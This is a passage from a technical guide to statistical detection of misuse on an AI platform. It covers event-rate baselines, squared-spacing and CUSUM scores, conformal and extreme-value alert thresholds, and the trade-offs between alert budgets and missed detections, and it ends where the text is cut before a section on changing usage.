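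This score also handles persistent activity better than an hourly forecast does, because it compares the rate with its long-run level, while the forecast soon adapts to a thief's requests. If the rate stays the same, a second hour at 65 raises the probability that the rate exceeds 1.5 times its long-run level from 0.52 to about 0.68. This works only while the operator excludes the thief's requests from the long-run level.

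In *A real-time spatio-temporal syndromic surveillance system with application to small companion animals*, Hale, Sánchez-Vizcaíno and colleagues (2019) tested exceedance probabilities on simulated outbreaks, using records from 458 British veterinary premises. Their model predicts the proportion of consultations for stomach and bowel disease rather than a rate of events, but it also has a random Gaussian term for unexplained variation. To simulate outbreaks, they raised that proportion from around 4 or 5% to between 10 and 20% at selected premises. They declared an outbreak when the exceedance probability passed 0.9.

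At the lowest threshold, which counts any increase above expectation, the system detected 14 of 15 simulated outbreaks, six on the first day, seven a day later and one after two days. In one scenario, a higher threshold delayed detection by a day and a still higher one missed the outbreak. Hale and colleagues found no false positives in 100 runs for each of three areas, but those runs reused the same month of data with different random seeds, so they are weak evidence of how often other months would cause false alarms.

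Sharing information between neighbouring premises helped when an outbreak affected all of them, but hid some of the evidence when only one was affected, because its healthy neighbours lowered the estimate. An operator who links similar accounts in one model should expect the same trade-off between detecting a coordinated campaign and detecting one stolen key.

### Rescaling time

Hourly counts ignore how requests are spaced within the hour. To score the spacing while allowing for the daily cycle, an analyst can replace clock time with the expected number of events so far:

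Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du.

By the time-rescaling theorem, if λ is the correct rate, the events form a Poisson process with rate 1 when time is measured in expected events. The gaps between them are then independent and exponential with mean 1. A 90-second gap in the afternoon, at 40 requests an hour, and a 15-minute gap at night, at 4 an hour, both have a rescaled length of 1, so the analyst can compare them directly.

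For models with random or self-exciting rates, λ(t) has to be the expected rate given everything logged before t. In a log-Gaussian Cox process (LGCP), this estimate falls during a silence and rises after each request. If the analyst uses a curve fitted to the whole log, including the events being scored, the gaps will look too regular.

### Why likelihood can mislead

The likelihood of the event times can rank activity in the wrong order when used as an anomaly score. With a constant rate λ, the log-likelihood of N events over a period T is N log λ − λT. Suppose the fitted rate is 40 requests per hour. If time is measured in hours, a normal hour with 40 requests scores 107.6 and an hour with 65 scores 199.8, so the busier hour looks more normal. In minutes, the scores are −56.2 and −66.4, and the order reverses. The likelihood is a density, so changing the unit of time shifts the log-likelihood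 by an amount that depends on the number of events.

Comparing each score with its distribution in normal hours removes this problem. But the formula contains only the number of events, so 40 requests within one minute still score the same as 40 spread over the hour.

*Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* (Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues, 2021) also describes weaknesses in the usual tests of rescaled times. One version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the events are spread evenly over the period, but its result hardly changes if there are far too few of them. Another compares the gaps between events with an exponential distribution. Removing every event in the second half of the period barely affects its result, because this creates only one unusually long gap.

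### The sum of squared spacings

Shchur and colleagues proposed a statistic that depends on both the number of events and their spacing. If V is the rescaled length of the period and w₁ to w_{N+1} are the rescaled gaps, including those at the start and end, then

ψ = (1/V) Σ wᵢ².

If the model is correct, ψ averages close to 2 over long periods. Over one afternoon hour of the 40-request account, V is 40, the mean of ψ is 1.95 and its standard deviation is 0.43. If the account sends its usual 20 requests in the first half-hour and then goes silent, squaring the long final gap raises ψ to about 12. If it sends 80 requests at random times, the gaps shrink and ψ falls to about 0.98, so both high and low values are suspicious.

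These two effects can cancel. If a program sends 80 requests in 40 nearly simultaneous pairs, the tiny gaps within the pairs add almost nothing, and ψ has the same distribution as for 40 normal requests. The account has doubled its traffic without changing the score, so an operator should check the request count separately.

To apply the statistic to logs, Shchur and colleagues trained a neural point process on normal sequences and used its rate to rescale time. Because the trained model is never exactly right, they compared each new value of ψ with the values from the training sequences rather than with the distribution predicted by theory. For logs with several kinds of event, they rescaled each kind by its own rate and concatenated the results. An operator could combine requests, tool calls and refusals this way.

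They first tested whether the statistic could distinguish a unit-rate Poisson process from six alternatives, including processes with a lower rate, clustered events or an early stop. It performed best or close to best against five of them. It was weaker when events were too evenly spaced, which may matter for scripts that send requests on a timer.

The most relevant test used server logs from Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop used in research. The team ran it normally for about 14 hours, then injected network failures during another five hours and scored the logs in 30-second windows. When 1% of packets were corrupted, the squared-spacings statistic reached an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.759 for the likelihood and 0.621 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on gaps. Every method detected delays across all services easily, with AUCs from 0.947 to 0.998.

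Each kind of failure had only 22 abnormal windows, all from one ten-minute injection, so the results may not carry over to other servers. The failures were also accidents rather than misuse. In one of three comparisons on earthquake records, the statistic scored 0.926, worse than both the likelihood (0.969) and the test on gaps (0.987). Shchur and colleagues note that no single statistic can be best against every kind of anomaly.

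Adding a separate test for the event count does not always improve detection. When Shchur and colleagues used a standard method to combine tests of the event count and the arrival times, accuracy fell. A newer method, from *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), uses two complementary scores based on rescaled time. It applies a Bonferroni correction, which gives each of the two tests half of the permitted false-alarm rate. The researchers report better detection than earlier methods on synthetic and real data.

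### Single events that are unexpected or missing

A score for a whole window doesn't show which request was odd. *Event Outlier Detection in Continuous Time* (Liu and Hauskrecht, 2021) develops separate scores for events that should not have occurred and for missing events.

For an event at time t, their score is −λ₀(t), where λ₀ is the normal rate given the history. An event is suspicious if it occurs when the model expected few. To justify this, they assume that abnormal events arrive independently at a constant rate λ₁. The probability that an event is abnormal is then

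λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₀(t)).

Suppose a thief sends 2 requests an hour around the clock. In the afternoon, when the customer sends 40 an hour, a request has a 4.8% probability of coming from the thief. At night, when the customer sends 4 an hour, the probability is 33%. If the customer's office is closed and the customer normally sends 0.1 an hour, the probability is 95%.

Liu and Hauskrecht also prove a limit on the share of flagged events that are normal. If the operator flags every request that arrives when λ₀ is below 0.5 an hour, at most 0.5/(2 + 0.5), or 20%, of the flagged requests will be normal on average. But the operator has to know the thief's rate to calculate this limit, and a thief who works only in the afternoon will never be flagged. The score also misses bursts under a Poisson baseline, because the normal rate stays at 40 an hour even when ten requests arrive within 20 seconds.

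For an interval B with no events, the score is the number of events the model expected:

s(B) = ∫_B λ₀(u) du.

If B runs from one event to the next, the probability of a gap at least as long as B is e^(−s), where s is the score. A threshold of 7 therefore flags at most about 0.09% of normal gaps. At 40 requests an hour, the score reaches 7 after 10.5 minutes without a request. At 4 requests an hour, it takes 105 minutes.

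Even when a probability of this kind is small, there can be a substantial chance that no events are missing. If a faulty logger drops each request with probability 0.1 and the normal events are Poisson, the probability that an empty interval with a score of 7 contains at least one dropped request is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%. If the logger drops every request, the probability is 99.9%.

Liu and Hauskrecht tested the scores on simulated events and on records from intensive-care patients, adding and removing events at random. They also gave the model related events as context, such as a blood test for potassium that might lead a doctor to prescribe potassium chloride. For extra doses of that drug, the AUC was 0.878 with the context, 0.839 without it and 0.733 for a simple method based on the length of gaps between events. In an AI log, prompts could provide similar context, since a tool call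 that follows no prompt is more suspicious than one that follows a prompt.

They then checked the 24 highest-scoring unexpected and missing events by hand in the original clinical records. They judged 13 to be clinically relevant, three probably relevant and eight not relevant. Missing events were relevant more often than unexpected ones (nine of 12, compared with four of 12). They did not check a sample of low-scoring cases, so the benefit over choosing records at random is unknown.

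The theory assumes that the training data contains only normal events. *Unsupervised Event Outlier Detection in Continuous Time* (Nath, Lui and Liu, 2024) tested a version of the method without context on data where 20% of the training sequences contained added outliers. It reached an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A new method that tries to remove the outliers during training reached 0.61 to 0.78. The added outliers may not fully explain the older method's low scores, because most of the datasets differed from those in the earlier study.

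### Accumulating weak evidence

A thief who adds 10 requests an hour to the 40-request account rarely produces a remarkable hour, but the small excesses add up. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S. After each hour with n requests and an expected count μ, the operator updates it with

S = max(0, S + n ln r − (r − 1)μ).

The factor r is how much the operator thinks abnormal activity would multiply the rate. The amount added is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the probability of n requests at rate rμ divided by their probability at the normal rate μ. The normal rate can change every hour with the daily cycle. Resetting negative totals to zero keeps a quiet morning from offsetting a suspicious afternoon. *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms* (2023) describes this as repeating a sequential test for increases only.

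With r = 1.5 and μ = 40, an hour with 60 requests adds 4.3 to the CUSUM total and an hour with 40 subtracts 3.8. Starting from zero, hours with 60, 40, 60 and 60 requests give totals of 4.3, 0.5, 4.9 and 9.2. A threshold of 7 raises an alert in the fourth hour, although every hour stayed below the single-hour limit of 65. To detect a lasting fall in activity, the operator can run a second CUSUM with r below 1.

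The table compares the rules on two attacks. All three raise a false alarm about once every 5,000 to 6,000 hours if normal counts are Poisson with a mean of 40. The CUSUM figures are approximate and are calculated with its total starting at zero.

| Rule | Chance of detecting 30 extra requests in a single hour | Average delay for 10 extra requests every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or more requests in an hour | 74% | 42 hours |
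| CUSUM with r = 1.5, threshold 7 | 66% | 11 hours |
| CUSUM with r = 1.25, threshold 7 | 22% | 7 hours |

CUSUM detects the small, lasting increase much sooner, but the hourly limit is better for the brief spike. Setting r closer to 1 makes this difference larger. An operator worried about both attacks can run both rules and allow for the extra false alarms.

The one-hour window has an advantage for a one-hour spike when every rule has a similar false-alarm rate, as in the table. This is compatible with a theorem from a paper on detecting gamma-ray bursts with small satellites. *Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any fixed window, there is a CUSUM that detects everything the window detects at the same significance level. But this CUSUM also repeats all the window's false alarms and can add its own, so its false-alarm rate can be higher.

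### Scanning many windows and accounts

The length of an attack is usually unknown, so an operator may want to check many windows. A scan statistic calculates a score for each window and keeps the highest. For a window with n requests and an expected count μ below n, a common score is

LR = 2[n ln(n/μ) − (n − μ)].

The square root of the Poisson deviance is roughly the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts. One hour with 50 requests instead of the expected 40 scores 1.5, while eight such hours together score 4.3.

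The choice of windows can affect which events a detector catches. Ward and colleagues report that 135 of the 953 gamma-ray bursts that the Fermi satellite's monitor detected in its first four years triggered it on timescales that an earlier instrument did not check. Their algorithm, Poisson-FOCuS, runs the CUSUM for every value of r above 1 at once, which is equivalent to checking windows of every length. It takes about half the computation of the usual grid of windows that double in length. An operator using it would not have to choose r but would still need a separate baseline for the normal rate.

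Scan statistics can also search across groups. Allévius and Höhle describe methods for outbreaks that appear only weakly in any single data stream, as when an abuser spreads requests over 20 accounts. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) presents a version that needs only case counts. It estimates the expected count from each area's share of all cases. With accounts in place of areas, an account that normally sends 1% of the platform's requests has an expected count of 60 in an hour when the platform receives 6,000. Because the expected count rises with the platform's total, a surge that affects every customer equally raises no alarm.

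Hale and colleagues object that this method can't tell a rise in disease from a rise in the local population. Similarly, a customer's share of requests on an AI platform could rise harmlessly because its business is growing faster than the others'. *Score-Based Change-Point Detection and Region Localization for Spatio-Temporal Point Processes* (2026) combines scanning with CUSUM. Its method adds up anomaly scores for individual events within many candidate regions and estimates the affected region when it raises an alarm. An operator could use groups of accounts in place of regions, but would have to define the candidate groups beforehand.

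### Overdispersed counts

The Poisson CUSUM raises far too many false alarms on overdispersed counts. On the account whose prompts each trigger eight model calls, the rule with r = 1.25 and a threshold of 7 would raise one about every 15 hours instead of one in more than 5,000 hours.

One remedy is to replace the Poisson likelihoods with negative binomial ones. If the variance is μ + μ²/κ, the update becomes

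S = max(0, S + n ln[r(κ + μ)/(κ + rμ)] − κ ln[(κ + rμ)/(κ + μ)]).

With r = 1.5 and κ = 10.6, which gives the account the same variance as the LGCP with σ = 0.3, an hour with 60 requests adds only 0.8 to the score instead of 4.3, and an hour with 40 subtracts 0.6 instead of 3.8. The operator will therefore need more hours of evidence to detect the same thief.

Small errors in the baseline also accumulate. If the account averages 45 requests an hour but the baseline predicts 40, the Poisson rule with r = 1.25 raises an alarm about every 30 hours, even though no single hour looks unusual. An hourly limit of 65 is much less sensitive to this error.

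An operator can also accumulate evidence from the LGCP's tail probabilities, which already allow for overdispersion. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes methods that treat each probability p as the outcome of a fair bet. In one version, the operator multiplies a running total by 0.5/√p after each hour. A probability of 0.5 lowers the total by 29%, while six hours in a row at 0.1 multiply it by about 16. If the baseline is correct and the probabilities are independent and uniform, the total does not tend to grow.

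Persistent busy periods make it difficult to accumulate evidence over time. If the LGCP updates its forecast every hour, the probabilities are close to independent, but the evidence against a persistent thief soon stops accumulating. If the forecast excludes the last day's data, the thief remains visible, but an ordinary busy afternoon also produces several low probabilities in a row. *Online Change Point Detection for Multivariate Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes Time Series* (2026) studies how to detect a change in rate when successive periods are dependent. For a usage log, the operator can measure the effect by running the score over past weeks of normal activity and counting the false alarms.

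## Setting the alert threshold

An anomaly score ranks activity from ordinary to strange, but the operator still has to choose the score at which someone investigates. A practical starting point is the number of alerts reviewers have time to read, because an unread alert is useless. The operator can use that number to set a false-alarm rate, then choose the threshold that produces that rate.

### Working back from the alert budget

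An operator that scores 100,000 accounts every hour runs 2.4 million tests a day. A false-alarm probability of 0.0001 per test produces 240 false alerts a day, and a probability of 0.000001 produces about two.

Two reviewers who each spend eight hours a day on alerts, at 20 minutes per alert, can handle 48 alerts a day. The false-alarm probability per test can therefore be at most 48 in 2.4 million, or one in 50,000. For the 40-request account, a Poisson baseline with a known rate reaches this level at a threshold of 69 requests an hour. An LGCP with a log-rate standard deviation of 0.3 needs a threshold of about 139. A thief who added 60 requests an hour to such an account would pass that threshold in only about 2% of hours.

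An automated second stage, like the investigating agent in Datadog's pipeline, allows a much lower threshold. If it can check 10,000 alerts a day, the permitted false-alarm probability rises to one in 240 and the LGCP threshold falls to about 90. The same thief would then exceed the threshold in about 74% of hours. Extra reviewing capacity can therefore improve detection as much as a better model can.

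### The base-rate problem

Even a low false-alarm rate can leave reviewers with mostly false alerts, because misuse is rare. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 accounts misuse the system on a given day. The detector flags 80% of them and 0.1% of the others, which gives 8 true alerts and 100 false ones. Only about 7% of the alerts are true. In general, Bayes' theorem gives

P(misuse | alert) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

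where π is the share of accounts that misuse the system, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. To make half of the alerts true without losing any detections, the operator would have to cut f from 0.1% to 0.008% of accounts a day.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for a small computer network. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that one record in 50,000 belonged to an intrusion. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 records, 66% of alarms would be true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. Keeping detection perfect but raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%.

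Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. He also cited research on power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time, though nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. His example assumes brief attacks. A thief who uses a stolen key for a week gives the detector many more chances to catch him. Axelsson acknowledged this for intruders who pose as legitimate users.

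Unusual activity can be a better guide where the problem is more common. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) trained a detector on hospital records to find treatment decisions that were unusual for a patient's condition. A panel of 15 critical-care experts reviewed a sample of 222 alerts and judged between 25% and 66% of them useful, depending on the type of decision and the strength of the anomaly. The share was highest among the strongest outliers. Hauskrecht and colleagues cite estimates that medical errors affect at least 6% of hospital patients, whereas the rate in the example above is one account in 10,000.

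### The model's own tail probability

The simplest way to set the threshold is to trust the baseline's predictive distribution. The operator calculates the tail probability of each new count and raises an alert if that probability is below one in 50,000. This method needs no further data, and the threshold follows the daily cycle.

Setting the threshold from a model requires accurate probabilities for events so rare that the analyst may never have seen one. For example, if 100,000 accounts like the 40-request one follow the log-Gaussian Cox process (LGCP), the Poisson threshold of 69 would produce about 86,000 false alerts a day instead of the 48 expected under the Poisson model.

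A smaller error in an otherwise correct model also matters. If the log-rate standard deviation is 0.35 rather than the fitted 0.3, counts of 139 or more are about eight times as common as the model predicts. The difference in standard deviation would be hard to notice in ordinary hours.

### A quantile of held-out scores

An operator can avoid relying on the tail of the fitted distribution by measuring how often normal activity reaches each score. The operator fits the baseline on one period, scores normal activity from a later period, and sets the threshold at the value that the desired fraction of those scores exceeds.

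The drawback is the amount of data required. At a rate of one in 50,000, a single account's hourly scores exceed the threshold about once every 5.7 years. A month of logs from all 100,000 accounts contains 72 million hourly scores, of which about 1,440 would exceed the threshold. If those scores were independent, the estimated false-alarm rate would have a relative error of about 3%.

Pooling scores works only if a given score means the same thing for every account. Raw counts don't meet this condition, but tail probabilities should if the model fits each account about equally well. The scores are not fully independent, because a public holiday or an outage affects many accounts at once. A threshold set from a month with no such day can be too low if the next month has one.

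### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods use the same held-out scores but add a guarantee that holds for any number of them. Suppose higher scores are more anomalous and the operator has n scores from normal hours, called the calibration set. The conformal p-value of a new hour is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the operator alerts whenever p is at most α, the false-alarm probability is at most α. This is because a normal new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the n calibration scores and the new one, so its probability of being among the k highest is k/(n + 1). Ties make the p-value larger, which can only lower the false-alarm probability.

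The guarantee holds even if the baseline is poor, although a poor baseline will detect little. It requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. The operator must also fit the baseline on separate data and keep the scoring rule fixed. As *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* notes, data collected over time often violate exchangeability because successive observations depend on each other. Scoring each count against its forecast removes much of this dependence, but a customer's growth or a new kind of agent can still make new scores differ from old ones. Adaptive conformal methods relax the exchangeability requirement by adjusting the threshold as results arrive.

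With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). An account with three days of hourly history therefore can't have a p-value below 1/73, or 0.014, even if its traffic rises a thousandfold. To alert at a rate of one in 50,000, the operator needs at least 49,999 calibration scores. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) starts from the same limit to set thresholds from a few examples. Methods that reuse data for both fitting and calibration make better use of a short history, but most of them have weaker guarantees. Replacing the ranks with a smooth curve allows smaller p-values but loses the guarantee altogether.

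### What the guarantee averages over

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but an operator usually has just one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress that an unlucky set can give too many false alarms for as long as it is used.

For independent scores with no ties, the false-alarm rate of a threshold p ≤ k/(n + 1) follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With n = 49,999 calibration scores and k = 1, the threshold is the highest score. The average false-alarm rate is one in 50,000, but about one calibration set in seven gives more than twice that rate.

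*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for a stricter cutoff that keeps the false-alert rate below α with a chosen probability. For example, with 999 calibration scores and α = 1%, an operator who wants 95% confidence should alert at p ≤ 0.005 rather than p ≤ 0.01. If α is one in 50,000, the same confidence requires about 150,000 calibration scores.

Undetected abuse in the calibration set usually has the opposite effect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that outliers in this set tend to have high scores, which raises the p-values of new anomalies and lowers the false-alarm rate below its nominal level. Suppose a million calibration scores include 100 from abusive hours, all higher than any normal score. With a p-value threshold of one in 50,000, a new hour triggers an alert only if its score is higher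 than at least 81 of those 100. The operator sees few false alarms and may not realize how much abuse the detector misses.

### Calibrating by group and across windows

A threshold that is right on average can be wrong for particular hours or customers. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026), a particle physics study, compares each shower of particles only with calibration showers in the same energy range, so the false-alarm guarantee applies within every range. An operator could group activity by hour of the day and account type in the same way.

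Grouping scores by hour of the day, working day or day off, and ten account types gives 480 groups. The month's 72 million scores would average 150,000 per group, though small groups would have far fewer. An operator with less data could use broader groups, such as day and night, and rely on the baseline to account for the remaining differences.

The physics study also searches many regions of the detector for the most anomalous one. It compares the highest score with the highest score from each normal shower, so the calibration accounts for both the number of regions and the correlations between them. An operator who scores each account over one hour, eight hours and a day can likewise take the highest of the three scores and calibrate it as a single test. Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by three would be stricter than necessary because the windows overlap.

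### Extreme-value fits to the tail

With too few scores to observe the threshold directly, an analyst can extrapolate from the highest ones. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, use the theory that engineers apply to the height of dikes. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level t roughly follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The procedure has four steps:

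1. Collect n scores, typically about 1,000, and set t at their 98% quantile.
2. Subtract t from each of the N scores above it.
3. Fit the Pareto distribution's scale s and shape γ to these excesses by maximum likelihood. A positive γ means a heavy tail.
4. For a desired false-alarm probability q, set the alert threshold at

z = t + (s/γ) [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1].

When γ is zero, the formula becomes z = t + s ln(N/(qn)).

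For example, suppose there are 10,000 scores, each equal to −log₁₀ of the baseline's tail probability. If t is 2 and the 200 excesses give s = 0.6 and γ = 0, the threshold for q = 1/50,000 is 6.1. The operator should therefore alert only when the baseline's tail probability is below about 0.0000007. This cutoff is far stricter than one in 50,000 because the extrapolation corrects for the baseline's underestimate of extreme counts.

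Small errors in γ have large effects on the threshold. If γ were 0.1 instead of zero, the threshold would be 8.0. The standard error of γ from 200 excesses is about 0.07, so an operator could hardly tell the two values apart from the data. An operator should calculate the threshold for several plausible values of γ before relying on a very small q.

Siffer and colleagues also update the threshold as data arrive. If a new score lies between t and z, the algorithm adds it to the excesses and refits the distribution. It excludes scores above z so that anomalies don't raise the threshold. Each update took an average of 0.35 milliseconds on a laptop, so 2.4 million tests would take about 14 minutes.

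They tested the method on labelled internet traffic, looking for attackers who scan a network for weaknesses. With q = 0.0001, it detected 86% of malicious flows with a false-positive rate of just under 4%. This rate can be much higher than q because it counts every harmless flow in a flagged 50-millisecond window. But an operator could not use a detector that flagged 4% of 2.4 million hourly tests a day, which would be 96,000 daily alerts.

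The theory assumes independent values from a distribution that doesn't change. For drifting data, Siffer and colleagues subtract a moving average before setting the threshold. This removes changes in level but not in spread or shape. In a test on satellite measurements, the upper limit stayed too high because the algorithm kept large peaks from an earlier period.

### Average run length

A false-alarm probability per test is awkward to use with CUSUM because each total depends on the previous one. The usual measure is the average run length, the average time from the start of monitoring to the first false alarm. For 100,000 accounts to produce 48 false alarms a day, each account should average one about every 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years.

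An operator can set the threshold by simulating long series of normal counts from the baseline, running the CUSUM on each until it raises an alarm, and averaging the times to alarm. The operator then adjusts the threshold and repeats the simulation until the average reaches the target. If busy periods persist, resampling whole days or weeks of real logs is safer because the simulated series then contain those periods too.

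For a CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios, the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the threshold. The Poisson rule tuned to a 25% increase had a threshold of 7 and gave a false alarm every 5,000 to 6,000 hours. Raising the threshold to about 9.2 lengthens that interval to 50,000 hours. A thief who adds 10 requests an hour would then go undetected for about nine hours on average instead of seven. An operator using an hourly limit would have to raise it from 65 to 69 to reach the same false-alarm rate, and the average detection delay would grow from 42 hours to 160. A CUSUM is therefore the better choice for detecting small, lasting attacks when the operator can handle few alerts.

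*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* describes a different guarantee for totals that multiply bets on p-values. If the total starts at 1 and each bet is fair, the probability that it ever reaches a level L is at most 1/L. With L = 100, at most 1,000 of the 100,000 accounts would be expected to have a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts.

The drawback is slow detection of changes that start late. The total that is multiplied by 0.5/√p every hour typically falls to about 0.01 after an ordinary day. If an attack then gives a p-value of 0.1 every hour, the total takes 21 hours to reach 100, compared with 11 hours from a fresh start. Versions that mix in bets started at later times reduce this delay.

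### Controlling the share of false alerts

A reviewer may care less about the number of false alarms per test than about the share of alerts that waste time. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it for a batch of accounts as follows:

1. Calculate one p-value for each of the m accounts and sort them from lowest to highest.
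2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, where α is the tolerated false discovery rate.
3. Flag the k accounts with the lowest p-values.

With 100,000 accounts and α = 20%, a single anomalous account triggers an alert only if its p-value is 0.000002 or less. If eight accounts have p-values of 0.000016 or less, all eight trigger alerts. The threshold therefore loosens as more accounts look anomalous. On days when no account is misusing the system, every alert is false, so the procedure raises alerts on at most one in five such days.

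This control does not increase the detector's power. If the ten abusive accounts have p-values around 0.001, about 100 normal accounts have p-values at least as low, and the procedure will usually flag no accounts. The procedure also doesn't cap the number of alerts, so a widespread attack can still exceed the budget.

The procedure needs p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values meet this condition when accounts share a calibration set but are otherwise independent. But Fisher's test, which an analyst might use to combine evidence from related accounts, fails because an unlucky calibration set shifts all their p-values together. With three times as many tests as calibration scores, its false-alarm rate approaches 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

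Shared shocks can also cause bursts of false alerts. If a software update makes thousands of customers' agents retry failed calls, their p-values fall at the same time, and most of that day's alerts may be false. The long-run average false-alert rate could still be acceptable, but reviewers would have to handle the whole burst at once.

Controlling false discoveries over time is also harder, because the operator must decide on today's alerts without knowing tomorrow's p-values. Online versions of the procedure exist but are more conservative. A simpler option is to run the batch procedure once a day, which delays alerts by up to a day, and to keep a separate hourly limit for extreme activity.

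### Checking the calibration

Before using a threshold, an operator should check whether the predicted probabilities match what happens. One tool is the probability integral transform, which converts each count y into its position in the predictive distribution:

u = P(N < y) + v · P(N = y)

where v is a random number between 0 and 1. The random part is necessary because counts are whole numbers. If the baseline predicts a Poisson count with mean 40 and the account sends 40 requests, u falls somewhere between 0.48 and 0.54.

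If the predictions are right, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean the predictions are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they are too wide. Too many high values mean the predicted rate is too low. If the LGCP is correct but the operator uses a Poisson baseline with the same mean, about 13% of hours fall in the top 1% of the predicted distribution.

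A histogram of u mainly tests the centre of the distribution, but the threshold depends on the far tail. The operator should therefore also compare the expected and observed numbers of scores beyond several levels. For 2.4 million tests a day, the expected numbers are 24,000 at the 1% level, 2,400 at 0.1%, 240 at 0.01% and 48 at the alert threshold. An excess that grows towards the extremes means the tail is heavier than the model predicts. Misuse also adds to the count, so reviewers should examine some of the excess scores before anyone raises the threshold.

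The daily total of false alerts can match the expected number even when the threshold is wrong for particular hours. Suppose the operator expects 48 false alerts a day and observes 48, but 40 come in the eight night hours, when 16 were expected, and 8 in the other sixteen hours, when 32 were expected. The night-time threshold is then too low, and the daytime threshold is so high that the detector misses attacks it could have caught. Comparing expected and observed false alerts by account type can also show that the baseline fits chat users but underestimates bursts of activity from coding agents.

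These counts need several weeks of data. One day with 60 false alerts instead of 48 would not be unusual even if alerts were independent, and shared busy periods make the daily totals vary more.

### Ranking instead of a fixed threshold

Some operators may prefer to give reviewers a ranked list to work down. The workload then stays fixed even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, because only the order matters.

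The most detailed evidence comes from public health. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group that covers up to five million data points a day. The team first tried rolling z-scores, which produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. The three reviewers gave up on the alerts and went back to browsing the data by hand, guided partly by the news. They couldn't tell whether few alerts meant a calm day or wrong thresholds. The new system ranks data streams by how far they depart from expectations.

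In a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as they had when browsing manually. They had found one or two events per session and now recorded up to 49. But the study didn't compare these results with those from a working alert system. The interface also changed, with new filters, maps and a form for recording events. Much of the gain may come from these changes, since reviewers were about five times as fast as with an earlier version that showed the ranked streams as plain charts. The study didn't measure how many important events reviewers missed.

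A ranked list has the same length however much misuse there is. If reviewers check the top 48 accounts on a day when nobody is misusing the system, all 48 checks are wasted. If 200 accounts take part in a coordinated attack, at least 152 of them go unchecked that day. Ranking still requires scores that are comparable across accounts. If the baseline's predictions were too narrow for coding agents, those agents would fill the list.

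An operator can combine the two approaches by ranking accounts by p-value for daily review and using a strict threshold for urgent cases. Google Cloud's *Operations Anomalies overview* describes a simpler compromise, in which the service labels anomalies in a company's API errors and delays as slight, moderate or severe according to their p-values. However, its model learns from only the previous six hours, so it may flag a regular morning rise in errors as an anomaly.

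### The costs of misses and false alarms

The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. If the probability of misuse is P, acting is worthwhile when P times the cost of a miss exceeds 1 − P times the cost of a false alarm, or

P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Liu and Hauskrecht flag a single event if it is more likely to be abnormal than normal, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff falls from a 50% probability that the event is abnormal to 9%. In the example of a thief who sends 2 requests an hour, the operator would then check the night-time requests, which each have a 33% probability of coming from the thief, but not the afternoon requests, which each have a 4.8% probability.

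In the base-rate example, 100 of 108 alerts are false. Reviewing all of them is worthwhile if a missed case is more than 12.5 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Suspending all 108 accounts is much harder to justify, because it would cut off 100 legitimate customers every day, or 36,500 a year. Some of them may run a business on the service. Even a quiet review harms the customer if a stranger reads their private conversations.

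The operator can use different thresholds for different responses. A low threshold might trigger an automated check of the account's metadata, and a higher one might trigger a human review. The operator might suspend an account only on strong evidence from the content. While a reviewer investigates, the operator can contain the damage by temporarily limiting request rates or asking the account holder to confirm a new access key.

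An operator can also wait for more evidence before acting on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Hauskrecht and colleagues built a similar delay into their hospital system, which raised an alert only if a treatment decision still looked unusual at the next daily assessment. Waiting works better for slow abuse of an account than for a runaway agent, which can spend a large sum within an hour.

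An average also doesn't show how false alarms are distributed across customers. A rate of 0.1% of accounts a day could mean that every customer has a false alarm about once in 1,000 days, or that 1% of customers have one every ten days and the rest have none. Customers with irregular but legitimate workloads are most likely to be in that 1%. The operator should count repeated false alarms for each account and fit a wider baseline for a customer after reviewers have cleared the same pattern several times.

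## Keeping the baseline valid as usage changes

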